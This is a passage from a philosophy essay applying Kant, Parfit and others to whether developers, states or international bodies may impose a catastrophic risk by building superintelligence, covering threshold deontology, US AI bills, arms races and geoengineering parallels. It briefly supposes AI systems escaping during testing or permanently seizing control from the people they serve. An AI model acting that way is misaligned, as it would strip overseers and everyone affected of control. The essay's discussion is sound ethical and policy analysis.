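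Even so, Kant's rule is very strict. If doctors had followed it exactly, few would have dared to try a new treatment. Kant's unfinished notes on smallpox inoculation show how hard he found it to approve even a treatment with good odds.

### Whether large numbers override the prohibition

Perhaps an act that would be wrong if done to save five lives is permissible if done to save billions. In a case Parfit calls Catastrophe, killing Green would save a million people from an exploding power station, and Parfit expects most of us to think the killing permissible. Judith Thomson disagrees, because she thinks each person has an absolute right not to be killed. But she notes that "some people start to feel nervous" when the number of people saved gets very large, and she gives the whole population of Asia as an example.

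Threshold deontologists think this nervousness is justified. They hold that killing or using people is wrong even when it would do somewhat more good, but permissible when enough is at stake. This fits most people's reactions, since they would not kill White to save five people but would kill Green to save a million. However, any threshold looks arbitrary. If it were a thousand lives, killing someone would be gravely wrong to save 999 people but permissible to save 1,000.

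Eight billion people could benefit, but the same eight billion could die, so the large number alone does not put a developer far above any sensible threshold. In Catastrophe, one person dies and a million live. In the standard case, the expected number of deaths is 400 million, and at most 7.6 billion people are expected to benefit, which is 19 for each death. At the ratio in Catastrophe, saving eight billion people would justify about 8,000 deaths, or a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Parfit does not say that a million is the minimum, so a lower ratio might be enough. Still, 19 to one is much closer to the five to one that most people reject in Bridge.

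The developer can object that Bridge and Catastrophe involve killing someone as a means, whereas in Tunnel, where the death is a side effect, most people accept one death to save five. It can also say that Green gains nothing by dying, while the people at risk from AI might themselves be cured. But that possible benefit is usually a reason to ask for their consent, and the developer, unlike the bystander in Tunnel, creates the danger.

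### Creating a new danger

Imagine a village of 1,000 people with a poisoned well that kills one person a week. An engineer could bring clean water by blasting a channel from a lake above the village, but the blast has a 5% chance of bursting the lake's bank and drowning everyone. The blast would kill 50 people on average, about as many as the well kills in a year. If the village would otherwise have no clean water for several years, the blast would save lives overall.

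Most of us would still not want the engineer to light the fuse while the villagers were asleep. Anyone who drowned would be the engineer's victim, whereas the villager who dies next week would not be, because the engineer did not poison the well. A strict consequentialist would see no deep difference between these deaths, and would say that the engineer should consult the villagers only if doing so would make things go better. On that view, the engineer could light the fuse even over their objections if the benefits outweighed the harms, which is hard to accept.

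The case would be different if the well were going to kill the whole village within days and there were no time to wake anyone. Bostrom's comparison with surgery for a fatal condition owes much of its persuasiveness to cases like that. Everyone will die eventually, but on an average day only about one person in 47,000 does. Green will also die one day, but that does not put her in the same position as the million people near the power station.

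Rescuers are sometimes right to create new dangers. A pilot may lift people off a sinking ship in a storm even though the helicopter could crash. Those people will drown if the pilot stays away, and the flight doesn't endanger people on shore. A superintelligence, however, would endanger healthy people as well as the sick, and most of the sick have more than a few hours to decide.

### Whether the cures need the danger

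The villagers would also ask whether the engineer had tried a filter. Parfit's Harm Principle permits serious harm only when there is no other way to achieve the aim. A threshold deontologist would not allow us to kill Green if a fire hose could prevent the explosion. Samuel Kerstein holds that good reasons can outweigh the ban on mere use, but even on his view, the benefits are a poor reason to break it if we can get them without doing so. The developer therefore has to show both that AI could save millions of lives and that saving them requires exposing people to this much danger, and doing so now.

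Narrower AI might save many of them. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, already helps medical researchers and does not make plans of its own. Bostrom accepts that specialised systems, or systems just short of human-level generality, could lead to medical breakthroughs, but he doubts they would cut death rates quickly, because many treatments must go through long clinical trials and then reach people worldwide.

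That doubt is reasonable, but the same obstacles would slow at least some of a superintelligence's cures. Even if it designed better trials and built factories faster, as it might, many people would probably still die in the first years after a launch. This weakens the claim that every day of delay causes 170,000 deaths.

If narrower AI succeeded, Bostrom's own reasoning would often favour waiting. If we became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, because people would face no more risk of death over those 50 years than they now face in about ten. This result depends on how much people value the distant future. In another of his models, where death rates fall sharply and people discount future years at 3% annually, the best pause is longer, but not dramatically longer.

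Narrower AI can weaken the developer's defence without matching superintelligence. If it could prevent half of all deaths, only the other half would count in favour of the more dangerous system. A delay that removed the danger could then last nearly 13 years before it caused more deaths than it prevented.

The developer could also build the same system more slowly. Bostrom warns that a pause might drive the work underground or into military programmes. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause, so that AI leapt ahead when it ended. These risks are serious, but Bostrom does not conclude that pausing is wrong. Most of them arise when governments design a pause badly or some developers evade it, so they are reasons to plan a pause carefully and include everyone in it.

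A company that stopped alone might achieve little, but Dario Amodei and Sam Altman have both called for developers to accept limits together, which suggests they don't think an agreement is hopeless. Until companies and governments have seriously tried to reach one, it is hard to believe that risking everyone's life is the only way to save the sick.

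## States, borders and Kant's idea of a will that speaks for all

An agreement to limit AI would be of little use if a developer could ignore it, so someone would need the right to enforce it. Kant treats enforcement separately from the rest of morality, in the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), which W. Hastie translated as *The Science of Right*. There he asks what people may force one another to do. Threats can't make you care about strangers, but other people may stop you from taking away their freedom whether or not you care about them.

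### From freedom to public law

Kant starts from one right that everyone has from birth, the right to freedom. He defines freedom as "independence of the compulsory will of another", as far as that is compatible with the same independence for everyone else. So nobody may bind you to more than you could bind them to in return.

On this view, an action is right if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a law that applies to all. People's purposes do not affect the result. Kant says that when a merchant buys goods, whether the merchant later makes a profit makes no difference to the rightness of the sale. The three versions of the standard case differ only in the developer's purpose, so the result is the same for all three.

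Kant next argues that force is right when it stops an action that hinders someone's rightful freedom, because such force is a "hindering of a hindrance of freedom". Pulling a kidnapper off a victim, for example, only stops the kidnapper from doing something he had no right to do.

This would settle matters if everyone agreed where one person's freedom ends and another's begins. Suppose two honest farmers disagree about the boundary between their fields. If one puts up a fence where she thinks the line runs and her neighbour pulls it down, each is imposing a private judgment on the other. Kant calls a condition with no common judge a state of nature. In his 1795 essay *Toward Perpetual Peace*, he argues that people in this condition wrong one another just by remaining in it, because each is a constant threat to the rest even when nobody attacks. I may therefore require my neighbour to join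 me under common laws or move away. Kant extends the duty to live under common laws to all people "who can mutually exert influence on one another", a group that today includes an AI company in California and a farmer in Malawi.

The law that ends the dispute has to come from an omnilateral will, one that unites everybody it binds. A decision by one party would only be that party's opinion backed by greater force, and a contract binds only those who make it. Gregory (2023), in *Does the Kantian state dominate?*, quotes Kant's explanation that only a united will can make law, insofar as "each decides the same thing for all and all for each". A legislature, a government and courts give this will a practical form. Kant calls life under them the civil condition, and thinks we have a duty to enter it.

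### A complaint for people nobody uses

A developer that trains a system with a 5% chance of killing everyone has decided, for everyone, how much danger is acceptable. The farmer might think 5% far too high, or might accept it for the sake of a sick child, but is subject to the developer's decision either way. This complaint holds even if no catastrophe happens and the developer is neither greedy nor dishonest and is not using the farmer for anything. It therefore covers dangers that are only side effects, which the ban on mere use seems to miss.

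Kant's idea of a will that speaks for all also helps with the paralysis problem, which arises because ordinary activities such as driving endanger people who have not agreed to them. A legislature that represents both drivers and pedestrians makes the traffic law, and either may drive if they meet its conditions. A careful driver therefore does not impose a private opinion about acceptable risk, but no comparable law covers the developer and the farmer.

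The complaint's weakness is that it concerns who decides, not how much danger is too much. It would apply to a tiny risk as well as a large one, and if a public authority approved the 5% risk, the complaint might no longer apply even though the danger was the same. Kant does limit what an authority may approve. A law must be one that a whole people could have agreed to in an "original contract", which is an idea for testing laws, not a historical event. He thinks hereditary nobility fails this test, because a people would never agree to give high rank to someone who had done nothing to deserve it. A law that let a company's shareholders get rich by endangering everyone's life would presumably fail too. It is less clear that a people could never agree to some danger in return for cures.

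### Whether a state dominates its own citizens

Arthur Ripstein's *Force and Freedom* (2009) is an influential account of Kant's political philosophy. As Gregory summarises Ripstein's view, a state that acts for a public purpose, namely to secure everyone's independence from everyone else, has a public will and is not just another powerful party imposing its own. Citizens need not actually agree to its laws, but it must be possible for them to agree. On this account, a regulator's decision to license an AI system for public reasons differs in kind from a company's decision to approve its own system.

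The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that someone can dominate you by having the power to interfere with you, even if they never use it, and that every state has that power over its citizens. Gregory accepts that this is a problem for Ripstein. A slave owner who interfered with his slaves only to stop them from hurting one another would be acting for a public purpose, but they would still be slaves. Dividing power among several branches of government does not solve the problem, since three slave owners who had to agree before doing anything would still dominate their slaves.

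Handing the decisions to a machine would not help either. Gregory discusses a thought experiment by Rainer Forst in which a machine, perhaps an AI, always makes laws that serve the public purpose and enforces them without question. Gregory thinks this machine would dominate people even though it has no private interests. If so, even a perfectly well-behaved superintelligence could not supply the omnilateral will by governing us.

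Voting gives citizens some control, but one person's vote decides an election only if the other votes are tied. Gregory compares this to a slave owner who promises to follow a slave's wishes if a tossed coin lands on its edge. Thomas Simpson adds that a majority can always form against any particular citizen.

Gregory replies that Kant asks for more than Ripstein thinks. A law must be one that everyone could agree to in the original contract, and the citizens must also actually agree to it through their votes. Ideally the vote would be unanimous. It seldom is, so a majority may decide, but only because everyone who belongs to a state is already committed to majority rule, without which the state could hardly make laws at all. Outvoted citizens therefore consent to the procedure, though not to the particular law.

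This reply is only partly convincing. Gregory argues against Ripstein that possible consent is not enough, but then relies on a commitment to majority rule that citizens have whether or not they accept it. Still, the reply implies that a public authority needs real votes from the people it binds. Kant would have given few of them the vote. He excluded all women, apprentices and most servants, though he said that the laws must respect the freedom of these "passive" citizens and let them work their way up to full citizenship. A farmer in Malawi has less standing under American law than an apprentice in Kant's republic, because the farmer cannot work up to a vote for Congress.

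### What a national licence would change

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The proposals differ in how early and how firmly the government would step in. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow,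 though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

Any of these would be an improvement in Kant's terms, because a company would no longer be the only judge of its own case. The MONITOR Act is the closest to a licence, but if a system can escape during testing, approval before release may come too late. The SAFE AI Act could allow earlier intervention. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials who could block models without binding standards might end up making the rules as they went along. Kant distinguishes laws, which a legislature makes, from decrees, in which a government decides particular cases, and he calls a government despotic if it also makes the laws it carries out.

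Kant's discussion of war suggests that a regulator's approval would not be enough for the standard case. He asks what right a state has to risk its citizens' lives in battle, and first gives an argument that he says a mere jurist might offer. According to this argument, a well-governed country has far more potatoes, chickens and people than a wilderness does. Since the ruler may use up the potatoes and chickens as products of the state's protection, he may apparently use up the people too. Kant replies that citizens are ends in themselves with a share in making the laws. They must therefore consent, through their representatives, to "every separate declaration of war" as well as to war in general. By the same reasoning, Congress would have to vote on each gamble with everyone's life and could not leave the approval to an agency.

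If Congress did vote for such a gamble, Kant would allow Americans who opposed it to complain but not to resist, because he thinks subjects may never resist their government, even when it is unjust. This is one of the least attractive parts of his theory, and it is especially hard to accept when the government's decision might kill its subjects.

Even a unanimous Congress would represent only about 340 million people, or 4% of those at risk. For everyone else, an American licence would replace one company's unilateral decision with one country's. This objection applies much more to granting a licence than to refusing one, because in granting it the United States accepts a danger on behalf of people it does not represent. Refusing to let a company build a dangerous system restricts a company under American law and makes people in Malawi safer.

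### Armaments and a neighbour's growing power

Kant thought states were in a state of nature with one another. He called this condition "wrong in itself in the highest degree", even if no state was fighting or had wronged another, because the strong prevailed and each state judged its own case. He also thought trade and settlement had already connected the world so closely that people everywhere felt a wrong done in one place.

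In section 56 of the *Doctrine of Right*, Kant describes two ways one state can threaten another without attacking it. One is "the active preparation of armaments", which gives the threatened state a right of prevention. The other is "the formidable increase of the power of another state" through the acquisition of territory. Kant thinks a neighbour's superior power alone can injure a weaker country before the neighbour acts, and that "in the state of nature an attack under such circumstances would be warrantable".

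The strategic version of the standard case seems to fit this passage well. A state that builds AI for its armed forces is preparing armaments. Kant ties the growth of power to territory, so applying the passage to a state that gains power from AI extends his view, but weaker countries would have at least as much reason to be afraid. On this reading, a rival may act before the system is finished. However, the state building the AI can usually make the same claim about its rival. If each may attack the other for becoming dangerous, the passage is a poor rule for states in this condition and mainly shows why they need to leave it.

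Kant had taken a different view two years earlier. In the appendix to *Toward Perpetual Peace*, he denies that weaker states may attack a neighbour just because it has become formidable, since a state that announced this policy would bring on the attack it feared. One way to reconcile the texts is to read section 56 as describing what states in a lawless world cannot complain about, and the essay as describing which policies are just. The essay is the better guide to AI policy. If a country announced that it would bomb its rival's data centres once the rival's models became too capable, the rival would have strong reason to hide them or strike first.

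Kant also describes how arms races begin. Standing armies lead states to outdo one another without limit, until keeping the peace costs more than a short war and they attack to be rid of the expense. He thinks a state's hoard of money would also provoke pre-emptive attacks if its size were not so hard for other states to judge. AI capabilities are also hard to judge from outside. A treaty would need inspectors who could measure them, but without a treaty, a rival might use inspections to decide when to strike.

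A state might argue that the AI race leaves it no choice. Kant considers a shipwrecked man who saves himself by pushing someone off a plank. He thinks a court should not punish the man, because no penalty could frighten him more than drowning does. But Kant holds that the act is still wrong, since "there cannot be a necessity that could make what is wrong lawful". The farmer in Malawi is like the person on the plank, who has threatened nobody. The racing state has a weaker excuse than the drowning man, because it usually has time to negotiate.

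### A league instead of a world government

If people leave the state of nature by forming a state, it seems that states should leave it by forming a world state. Kant agrees that reason recommends this in theory, but in practice he proposes a voluntary league that keeps the peace and protects its members' freedom. He argues that states already have their own lawful constitutions, so others may not force them into a larger one, and that they do not want a world republic.

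He also doubts that anyone could govern the whole world. In a passage quoted in *Noted*, he warns that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. According to *Kant's theory of peace*, he favoured a federation with coercive powers in the 1780s and a league without them in the 1790s, though he still described the stronger union as the ideal.

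Kant's league is a weak defence against AI because its members could leave at any time. A country could leave just as it was about to overtake the others, and a single launch might kill everyone. But a world government strong enough to police every data centre would be dangerous too, particularly if it kept the most powerful AI for itself. Kant expected a world despotism to collapse because distant officials would stop enforcing its laws, but a government that could replace those officials with AI might not collapse.

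States may be able to stay independent in most matters while giving an international body real power over one narrow danger. Philosophers have worked out how this might look for climate change.

### The geoengineering parallel

Solar geoengineering, or solar radiation management, means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. It resembles the standard case because one rich country could change the climate for everyone. The benefits might be large, but so might the side effects for people who never agreed to them.

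Stilz (2024), in *Collective Self-Determination and International Authority in Climate Governance*, draws on Kant to explain when an international body could have legitimate authority over such matters. The body must be needed to secure every people's ability to govern itself, its laws must be at least minimally just, a qualified majority of the world's peoples must authorise it, and it must leave peoples free to run their other affairs.

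Stilz argues that a small club of powerful countries may not impose good climate rules on everyone else, even if the rules worked. This would make the club's members legislators for the world and imply that other people's judgment did not matter. An AI agreement between the United States and China would have the same flaw. It might still save everyone's life, and a Kantian could welcome the limits it placed on the two countries. But the agreement would not entitle them to approve a dangerous launch on Malawi's behalf.

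Stilz would give votes to peoples rather than individuals. Geoengineering might help most of humanity while ruining harvests in a few countries, and voters elsewhere might know little about the people who would suffer. A law might therefore need majorities in both the Global North and the Global South, and perhaps among indigenous peoples too. Representatives of civil society could speak for people whose governments do not represent them. An AI catastrophe would harm the majority too, so this protection matters more for dividing the benefits of AI than for the danger itself.

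Once a law passed, it would bind even countries that voted against it, and other countries could use tariffs and trade sanctions against those that refused to comply. Before they do, Stilz requires a public process to show that the refusal is unreasonable. Her example is President George H. W. Bush's remark in 1992 that the American way of life was not up for negotiation. But a poor country may reasonably insist on burning coal until others help it develop renewable energy. A country that rejected limits on AI just because it wanted to win would be like the first case. A country that needed AI to make up for a shortage of doctors might be like the second, until others offered it a safe system.

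Sanctions are a weaker tool for AI than for climate change. Stilz reports that even the more optimistic studies find sanctions produce compliance in only about a third of cases. Emissions from a few noncompliant countries would slow progress on climate change, but a single AI developer might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

In an outline, *Who May Geoengineer II*, Patrick Taylor Smith suggests that if no such body appears, some actors could have a "revolutionary" permission to use geoengineering anyway. They would have to be largely innocent of climate injustice themselves and be able to speak legitimately for its victims. They would also have to succeed, not just have good intentions. But the countries with the best claim to this permission, such as the Marshall Islands, are the least able to use it, and those with the money and engineers have the weakest claim.

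One solution is delegation. Estonia cannot defend itself against Russia on its own, so it relies on NATO, and the Marshall Islands might similarly appoint an agent to carry out geoengineering for them. Patrick Taylor Smith thinks the islands would need real control over that agent, for example through independent audits or by releasing money in stages. He doubts they could keep such control if the agent were the European Union or one of Elon Musk's companies.

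A benevolent AI developer might claim to be acting for the world's sick in this way, but the sick have not appointed it, and they would find it even harder to control an agent that was building something more powerful than any government. The permission also applies less well to AI developers because it rests on the wrong that rich countries do to poor ones by warming the planet, and AI developers did not cause most of the diseases they hope to cure. If permission depends on success, a developer in the standard case could only find out whether it had permission by taking the risk.

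In *Collective Domination*, Langer (2020) is more sceptical that anyone's moral convictions could justify acting alone. Langer treats climate change as a case of imposing risk, and argues that emitters together dominate the people whose lives they disrupt. If two people sincerely believe they have a duty to act, but their plans are incompatible, neither may force the other to give way just by claiming a better understanding of right and wrong, because people have committed many atrocities with the same confidence, including those of colonialism. Kant says much the same about Europeans who seized land to civilise its inhabitants. He writes that the Europeans' "alleged good purposes cannot wash out the stain of injustice".

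Langer's argument also counts against some people who want to stop AI. Langer criticises Roger Hallam, a founder of the protest group Extinction Rebellion, for saying that democracy becomes irrelevant when a society acts so immorally. A saboteur who is certain that AI will kill everyone makes a similar mistake to a developer who is certain that AI is worth the danger. But the developer's plan is more final, because people can keep arguing about who is right if the developer waits, but not if it launches a system that kills them.

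### What international law already requires

International law already addresses danger that crosses borders, regardless of whether anyone is being used. In the Trail Smelter case, fumes from a Canadian smelter had damaged farms and forests in Washington State. The arbitrators held in 1941 that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury of this kind in another. This rule became known as the no-harm principle, and the United Nations' International Law Commission developed it in 2001 in draft articles on hazardous activities, which cover even a low probability of disastrous harm.

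Under these articles, a state should assess a dangerous activity, require prior authorisation for it, and notify and consult the countries it might affect. If they cannot agree, the state may still go ahead after taking their interests into account. Malawi would therefore be consulted but could not block the activity. The articles are not a treaty, and they cover harm from an activity's physical consequences, so lawyers could argue about whether they apply to software. The no-harm principle itself requires states to take appropriate care and does not hold them responsible for every accident.

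Another argument comes from the right to life in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, interpreted this right as requiring states to protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats, including threats from companies. It added that states should regulate companies under their jurisdiction whose activities directly and foreseeably endanger lives abroad. The European Court of Human Rights enforced a similar duty under its own convention in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), after a methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip killed 39 people. An expert report had warned the authorities of the danger two years before the explosion.

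Public warnings from AI developers' own staff could serve the same purpose as that report. If a catastrophe is foreseeable, a state that knows of the warnings and does nothing arguably violates the right to life. But the methane was a familiar danger that engineers could measure, while experts disagree about whether superintelligence would be dangerous at all. Courts also leave states much choice about how to protect people. And the United States has long denied that the covenant gives it duties to people outside its territory, so even with this argument, the farmer probably couldn't find a court able to order an American company to stop.

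### What a state may do in the meantime

Dangerous AI systems may well arrive before any institution that speaks for everyone. Kant limits what states may do in the meantime. He says that their rights in a lawless world are provisional, and become fully secure only in a universal union of states. Until then they may act on their own judgment, but even in war they must fight in a way that leaves it possible to live under common laws afterwards. He therefore rules out wars of extermination and subjugation, and treacherous methods that would destroy all trust. In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, he warns that a war of extermination could bring peace only "over the great graveyard of humanity", and concludes that the means that lead to such a war "must be utterly forbidden".

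The same principle applies to AI. A system that killed everyone would end any chance of a common law, and a system that gave one state permanent control over the rest might do so too. A temporary halt leaves that chance open. Some people whom AI might have saved will die during the halt, which is a reason to keep it short and to treat the sick by other means, but a legitimate authority could still approve the launch later. A state may therefore restrict its own developers without waiting for a world agreement, and it seems to have a duty to stop them from taking a gamble like the one in the standard case.

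A state may also defend itself, for instance by using AI to find and repair security flaws in its power grid. Kant allows a state that is forced into war to use any means of defence that does not make its own people unfit to be citizens. He is thinking of forbidden means such as using them as spies and poisoners, but an AI system that might permanently take control from the people it was meant to defend could make citizenship impossible for all of them.

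It is harder to say what a state may do to other states. It may press its rivals to accept common rules and offer to open its own laboratories to inspectors if they do the same. Kant also lets states unite against an "unjust enemy", one whose declared policy would make peace impossible if every state adopted it. They may take away its power to do wrong, but not divide up its territory. A government that announced it would risk everyone's life for supremacy would fit Kant's description of an unjust enemy better than one that raced reluctantly while asking for a treaty.

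Force would be easiest to defend if a rival were about to switch on a system that nearly everyone agreed would be deadly. But a state would probably be acting on its own disputed estimate of the danger. If the target had nuclear weapons, the attack could also start the kind of war it was meant to prevent. Trade sanctions and limits on advanced chip sales are much easier to justify, partly because other countries can reverse them if the estimate is wrong.

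The difficult case is a state that honestly believes a reckless rival will soon launch a more dangerous system unless the state launches its own first. Both acting and waiting would expose Malawi to danger, and nobody would have the authority to choose for the farmer. Even then, the state could tell other countries what it knew, ask them what they would accept, and choose the course that left them the most power to reverse its decision. It would also have to show that it had seriously tried to reach an agreement before the emergency, since a government that had refused to negotiate for years could hardly excuse itself by saying there was nobody to ask.
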